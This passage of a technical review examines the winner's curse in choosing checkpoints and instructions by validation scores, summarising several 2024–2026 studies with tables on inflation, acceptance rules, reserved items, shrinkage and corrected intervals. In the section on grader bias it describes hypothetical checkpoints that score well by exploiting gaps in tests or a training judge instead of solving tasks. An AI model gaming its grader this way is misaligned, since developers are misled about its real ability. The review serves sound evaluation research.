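Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, compared selection rules for reinforcement learning itself. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics with GRPO, using three random seeds, and saved ten checkpoints per run. They then tested the checkpoint that each rule chose on four harder mathematics benchmarks. Averaging their published results over all models and benchmarks gives:

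| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest recent training reward | 18.0% |
| Highest validation reward | 18.4% |
| Last checkpoint | 18.5% |
| Highest reward on uncertain problems | 19.2% |

The last rule, which Nguyen and colleagues propose, takes the training problems from the steps just before each checkpoint and averages the rewards on those where the model gave its own answers the lowest probability. Training already produces these probabilities and rewards, so the rule needs no extra test. However, the differences in the table are small compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of up to 13.9 points on one benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues also set the share of problems that count as uncertain separately for each model, which may favour their method.

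In these runs, selecting a checkpoint by validation reward did no better than keeping the last one. The Llama runs on MBPP are different because the model got much worse during training, so its checkpoints differed widely in true quality. Selection helps most when a run deteriorates. When a run levels off, most of the apparent difference between its later checkpoints can be noise.

### Reusing the same items for many decisions

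A team may use one validation set to choose a checkpoint, then again to choose a learning rate, and then again for the next model. Hu and Tang studied this kind of repeated use, but with instructions instead of trained weights. A language model followed a written instruction to do a task, and repeatedly tried to improve the instruction:

1. The model saw the current instruction and four mistakes it had led to, and wrote four new versions.
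2. The program scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, the same set in every round.
3. If the best version scored higher than the current instruction, it became the new current instruction. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance.

The loop ran for 20 rounds. The researchers then measured the real accuracy of the resulting instructions on 600 other items. In the main study, they wrote down their hypotheses and tests in advance and ran each setting with eight random seeds. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. TREC asks the model to sort questions into 50 types, Banking77 to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types, and GSM8K to solve grade-school word problems. *Inflation* is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its accuracy on the 600 other items, in points:

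| Setting | Inflation with 16, 64, 256 items | Real gain with 16, 64, 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3, 8.0, 1.4 | 13.7, 18.5, 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6, 5.4, 1.3 | 14.0, 19.8, 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2, 5.3, 2.7 | −0.6, 0.0, −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6, 12.2, 4.9 | 1.5, −1.1, 3.1 |

Inflation was between 13 and 20 points with 16 items, and between 1 and 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the loop with 16 items showed an improvement of 12.5 points even though the instruction had become slightly worse. A larger selection set clearly increased the real gain on TREC but not on the other two tasks, where there was little gain to find.

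The formula for the winner's curse assumes fresh items, so it applies only to versions that the loop accepted in the first round. Hu and Tang also had to account for the acceptance step, which makes the bias worse. Suppose a new version is truly 2 points worse than the current one, and the standard error of the comparison is 2 points. The new version looks better 16% of the time, and the loop reports only those cases as progress. In those cases, it appears about 1 point better on average.

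With this adjustment and estimates of the true spread from earlier pilot runs, the formula predicted first-round overstatements of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points for the three set sizes. The observed values were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. The predictions match only on average. On Banking77 with 16 items, for example, the formula predicted 7.0 points, but the observed value was 12.9.

In later rounds, the score overstated each accepted version's gain by less than the formula predicts for fresh items (5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 items). This may be because the current instruction already has a luckily high score on the same items, and a new version must beat that inflated score to be accepted. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. It could protect the loop from harmful changes, which were common. In runs where they tested every version on the 600 items, only 4% to 39% of those written after the first round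 were real improvements. But lock-in could also make the loop reject good versions, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

Stricter acceptance rules did not help. The study compared three of them with greedy acceptance:

- *A significance test.* The loop accepts a new version only if it wins significantly more often than it loses on the items where the two versions differ. With 16 items, four wins and no losses are not enough. The loops therefore rejected almost everything, and lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain in the two TREC settings.
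- *Selection and confirmation.* The loop chooses the best version on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. With 16 items, the final instructions were on average 1.6 points worse than with greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2.
- *A calibrated threshold.* The loop uses the pilot runs to estimate the true gain and accepts a version only if that estimate is positive. The result was 2.1 points worse, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +0.1.

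The last two differences could be due to chance, but the results give no reason to prefer these rules. They all use the same few items, and with so little evidence, a rule that rejects more of the harmful versions also rejects more of the useful ones.

Hu and Tang found the same inflation in GEPA, an existing program that improves instructions. They started it from the best instructions it had found before and gave it 16 validation items. GEPA reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In other GEPA runs, a larger validation set made the reported gains more accurate but didn't increase the real ones. The number of evaluations was the same, so the larger set left less computation for search, and runs with 256 items kept only 9 candidates while those with 16 kept 91. MIPROv2, which chooses from a fixed pool of instructions, gained more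 with the larger set, improving by 11.4 points on TREC with 256 items and 5.8 with 16.

Choosing a checkpoint is simpler than running such a loop, because the checkpoints already exist and the choice doesn't affect later training. The inflation figures are therefore more relevant to a team that reuses one validation set for many decisions. The study also used tasks with fixed answer keys and a deterministic grader, so its inflation comes from the choice of items. A grader that favours some outputs could add more.

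### Bias that more items cannot remove

Suppose the grader overrates some of the eight checkpoints more than others, so that its bias has a standard deviation of 2 points across checkpoints and is unrelated to their true quality. (If the bias were the same for all of them, it would not affect the choice.) With a limitless supply of test items, the sampling error disappears but the bias doesn't. The real share of the variance in scores is then 1/(1² + 2²), or 20%. The parts of the winner's lead, in points, are:

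| | 400 separate items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sampling error | 2.3 | 0 |
| Grader bias | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Apparent lead | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the developer retests the winner on new items with the same grader, the sampling error averages out and a lead of about 2.2 points remains. Only 0.4 points of that lead are real, although the retest seems to confirm all of it.

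The bias is probably related to quality if training used the same grader, because training rewards whatever the grader overrates. Say an early checkpoint solves 70% of programming tasks and exploits a gap in the tests on another 5%, so it scores 75%. A later checkpoint solves only 60% but has learned to use the exploit on another 30%, so it scores 90%. The developer chooses the later checkpoint, even though it solves fewer tasks. Adding more tasks with the same kind of tests wouldn't change the choice, because the exploit works on those too.

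Similarly, if the correlation between bias and true quality is below −0.5, the highest-scoring of the eight checkpoints is on average worse than a random one, even with unlimited items. At a correlation of −0.75, it is half a point worse.

*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, leaves this problem in place despite a careful selection procedure. Its GRPO runs save a checkpoint at every step. To choose one, the researchers generate new questions, remove any that appeared in training, and select the checkpoint with the highest score from the judge that also provided the training rewards. The new questions guard against choosing a checkpoint that has merely memorised its training examples, but one that exploits the judge could still score highest. The paper reports its results on separate benchmarks that played no part in the selection, so choosing a checkpoint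 by its judge score doesn't inflate the published scores.

Research on decisions outside machine learning has found a similar problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies rules that assign people to options, such as refugees to cities. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have done in a different city, so researchers often train a model to predict it and use the predictions to evaluate a new assignment rule. A common safeguard is to split the data in two, train a model on each half, and use one model to find the rule and the other to evaluate it.

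The safeguard works if the models' errors are only random. But two models of the same kind can have the same bias, for example because both are too simple or their training pulls uncertain predictions towards zero. The rule then exploits a mistake that the second model repeats. To show how large the effect can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee data in which no rule could do better than random assignment. The standard evaluation still showed an employment gain of about 60%.

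Such a bias can be hard to see in advance because the predictions can be accurate on the historical data and fail only on the unusual assignments that the new rule selects. Similarly, a judge model that is accurate on an early policy's answers can fail on a later checkpoint's. The simulation doesn't prove that the real refugee programmes failed. According to the paper, the researchers behind one of them have since established gains with a method that uses observed outcomes instead of predictions.

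A score can also rank checkpoints badly because it measures something different from the goal. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 checkpoints of a robot-control policy without running the robot. One common score is the average squared difference between the policy's actions and those in successful demonstrations. In simulation, its ranking had an average correlation of −0.22 with the actual success rates, and it never ranked the best checkpoint first. The robot can often correct small differences from a demonstration, but a single large one can make it drop the object.

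The ranking also depended on where the validation data came from. The validation loss, another standard score, had a correlation of 0.52 with success when computed on held-out demonstrations, but −0.47 when computed on recordings of policies acting with added noise. More of these recordings would have made the ranking more precise without correcting it.

### Items reserved for the final test

To remove the sampling part of the winner's curse from a reported score, a developer can set aside some items, use them for no decision, and test the chosen checkpoint on them once. Hu and Tang tried this on their loops. They scored the first and the current instruction on reserved items and compared the difference with the real gain. The table shows the errors for loops with 16 selection items, where the average real gain was 6.2 points:

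| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own report | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The loop's report after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 reserved items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 reserved items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 reserved items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Using 64 reserved items removes the average bias and takes only about a tenth as much evaluation as the loop had already done. But a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points (root-mean-square error), roughly the size of the gain it is supposed to measure.

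Comparing checkpoints on reserved items has the same difficulty. If the chosen checkpoint and the final one differ on 10% of items, 400 reserved items measure the gap between them with a standard error of 1.6 points. The developer would need about 4,000 items for a 1-point gain to be two standard errors above zero. If a disappointing result leads the developer to choose a different checkpoint, the reserved items have become part of the selection, and the developer needs a new set.

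*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes SIREN, a method that uses the same items both to select among candidates and to measure their performance. It takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and splits the items many times. In each split, it uses one part to set each candidate's weight and the other to measure the weighted average score. It then averages over the splits and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the effect of the selection.

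The mathematical guarantee requires weights that change smoothly, so it doesn't directly cover the usual rule of taking the top scorer. In the main experiments, each candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, which lies between 0 and 1. A candidate that scores 0.75 therefore gets only 5% more weight than one that scores 0.70. The result is close to the average quality of the shortlist, which could be well below that of its best member. A lower temperature setting would shift more weight to the highest scorers.

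### Shrinkage and wider intervals

*Shrinkage* needs no additional items. The developer multiplies each checkpoint's measured lead by h², so the winner's lead of 3.6 points in the first example becomes 0.6. To estimate h², the developer subtracts the known sampling variance from the variance of the measured scores, which would be 6.25 − 5.25 = 1 in the example. With only eight scores, however, the variance of the measured scores is very uncertain. About 45% of the time it would come out below 5.25, and the developer would estimate that the checkpoints don't differ at all.

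In the experiments by Hu and Tang, shrinkage removed most of the average bias but left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on the other tasks. It also can't detect grader bias, because a bias that stays with a checkpoint looks like a real difference in quality. With a bias of 2 points and 400 items, shrinkage and a fresh sample would both give a misleading lead of 2.2 points.

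Another option is to report the winner's score with a wider confidence interval. An ordinary 95% interval for one checkpoint tested on 400 items is about ±4.5 points. If the developer widens the intervals until there is a 95% chance that all eight are right, the winner's interval has at least a 95% chance of being right. The simplest such correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of checkpoints and gives ±6.3 points.

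*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents the *zoom correction*, which narrows the winner's interval when the contest isn't close. It assigns little of the allowed error to candidates too far behind to have had a realistic chance of winning. If one candidate is far ahead of all the others, its interval becomes almost as narrow as an ordinary one. The method works even when the candidates' errors depend on one another in unknown ways, as they do on shared items. For the eight checkpoints in the example, it would narrow the interval only a little, because a candidate drops out only if it trails by roughly 12 points. The interval also describes the average score that the grader would give, so a valid interval can still miss the true accuracy.

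None of these corrections changes which checkpoint is chosen. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) discusses this limitation and proposes choosing by weighing the expected improvement against the probability that a later test will find it statistically significant. The paper is about rules for assigning treatments, but the idea also applies to checkpoints. Suppose checkpoint X leads the final checkpoint by 2.0 points and differs from it on 20% of 400 items, while checkpoint Y leads by 1.5 points and differs on 4%. The standard errors are 2.2 points for X's lead and 1.0 for Y's. X has the larger lead, but Y is more likely to prove better than the final checkpoint in a new test. This method makes the developer more cautious about noise, but a lead caused by grader bias can also pass the test.

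### A second grader or a fixed rule

Checking for grader bias requires a second grader with different errors. In the example with unlimited items, the winner leads by 3.2 points on the first grader. Its lead would be about 0.6, the true value, on a second grader whose biases are unrelated to the first's. If the correlation between the two graders' biases were 0.8, the second lead would be 2.7, and the developer would probably take this as confirmation of the first result. Two judge models from the same developer may therefore be much less useful than one judge model and one set of tests.

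The second grader can also help choose the checkpoint. If the two graders' biases are unrelated, averaging their scores raises the real share of the winner's lead from 20% to 33%. If the biases have a correlation of 0.8, the share rises only to 22%.

An accurate but expensive grader, such as a careful human check, doesn't need many items to be worthwhile. If each checkpoint answers different items, accurate verdicts on 525 items per checkpoint lead to as good a choice as unlimited verdicts from a grader with a bias of 2 points, because the sampling error then does as much harm as the bias. If all the checkpoints answer the same items and any two differ on 10% of them, 125 items are enough.

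The developer can save money by using the cheap score only to make a shortlist. Kim and colleagues recommend this for robots, where each trial takes time and can damage equipment. Their score compares each of the policy's actions with the range of actions in successful recordings, and gives less weight to everything after a large deviation. On held-out demonstrations, it ranked the best checkpoint first in 44% of cases and in the top five in 95%. But if the grader is exploitable, the shortlist can consist entirely of checkpoints that exploit it, so it's safer to add a few from earlier in training, whatever their scores.

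The developer can also decide in advance which checkpoint to keep, such as the last one. This avoids the winner's curse, because no checkpoint is chosen for its score, and it gives every method in a comparison the same number of chances. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Qwen3 8B with clean rewards averaged 0.890 over the two fixed late evaluations, compared with an average best score of 0.900.

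A fixed rule can select a poor checkpoint if the run deteriorates, and Llama lost 15 points this way. The developer could use the most accurate grader available to choose a stopping point from a few pilot runs, and then use it for all later runs. This works only if the runs peak at similar times. The two clean Llama runs peaked at around step 59 on average, but with a standard deviation of 28 steps, so even a well-chosen fixed step could miss an individual run's peak.
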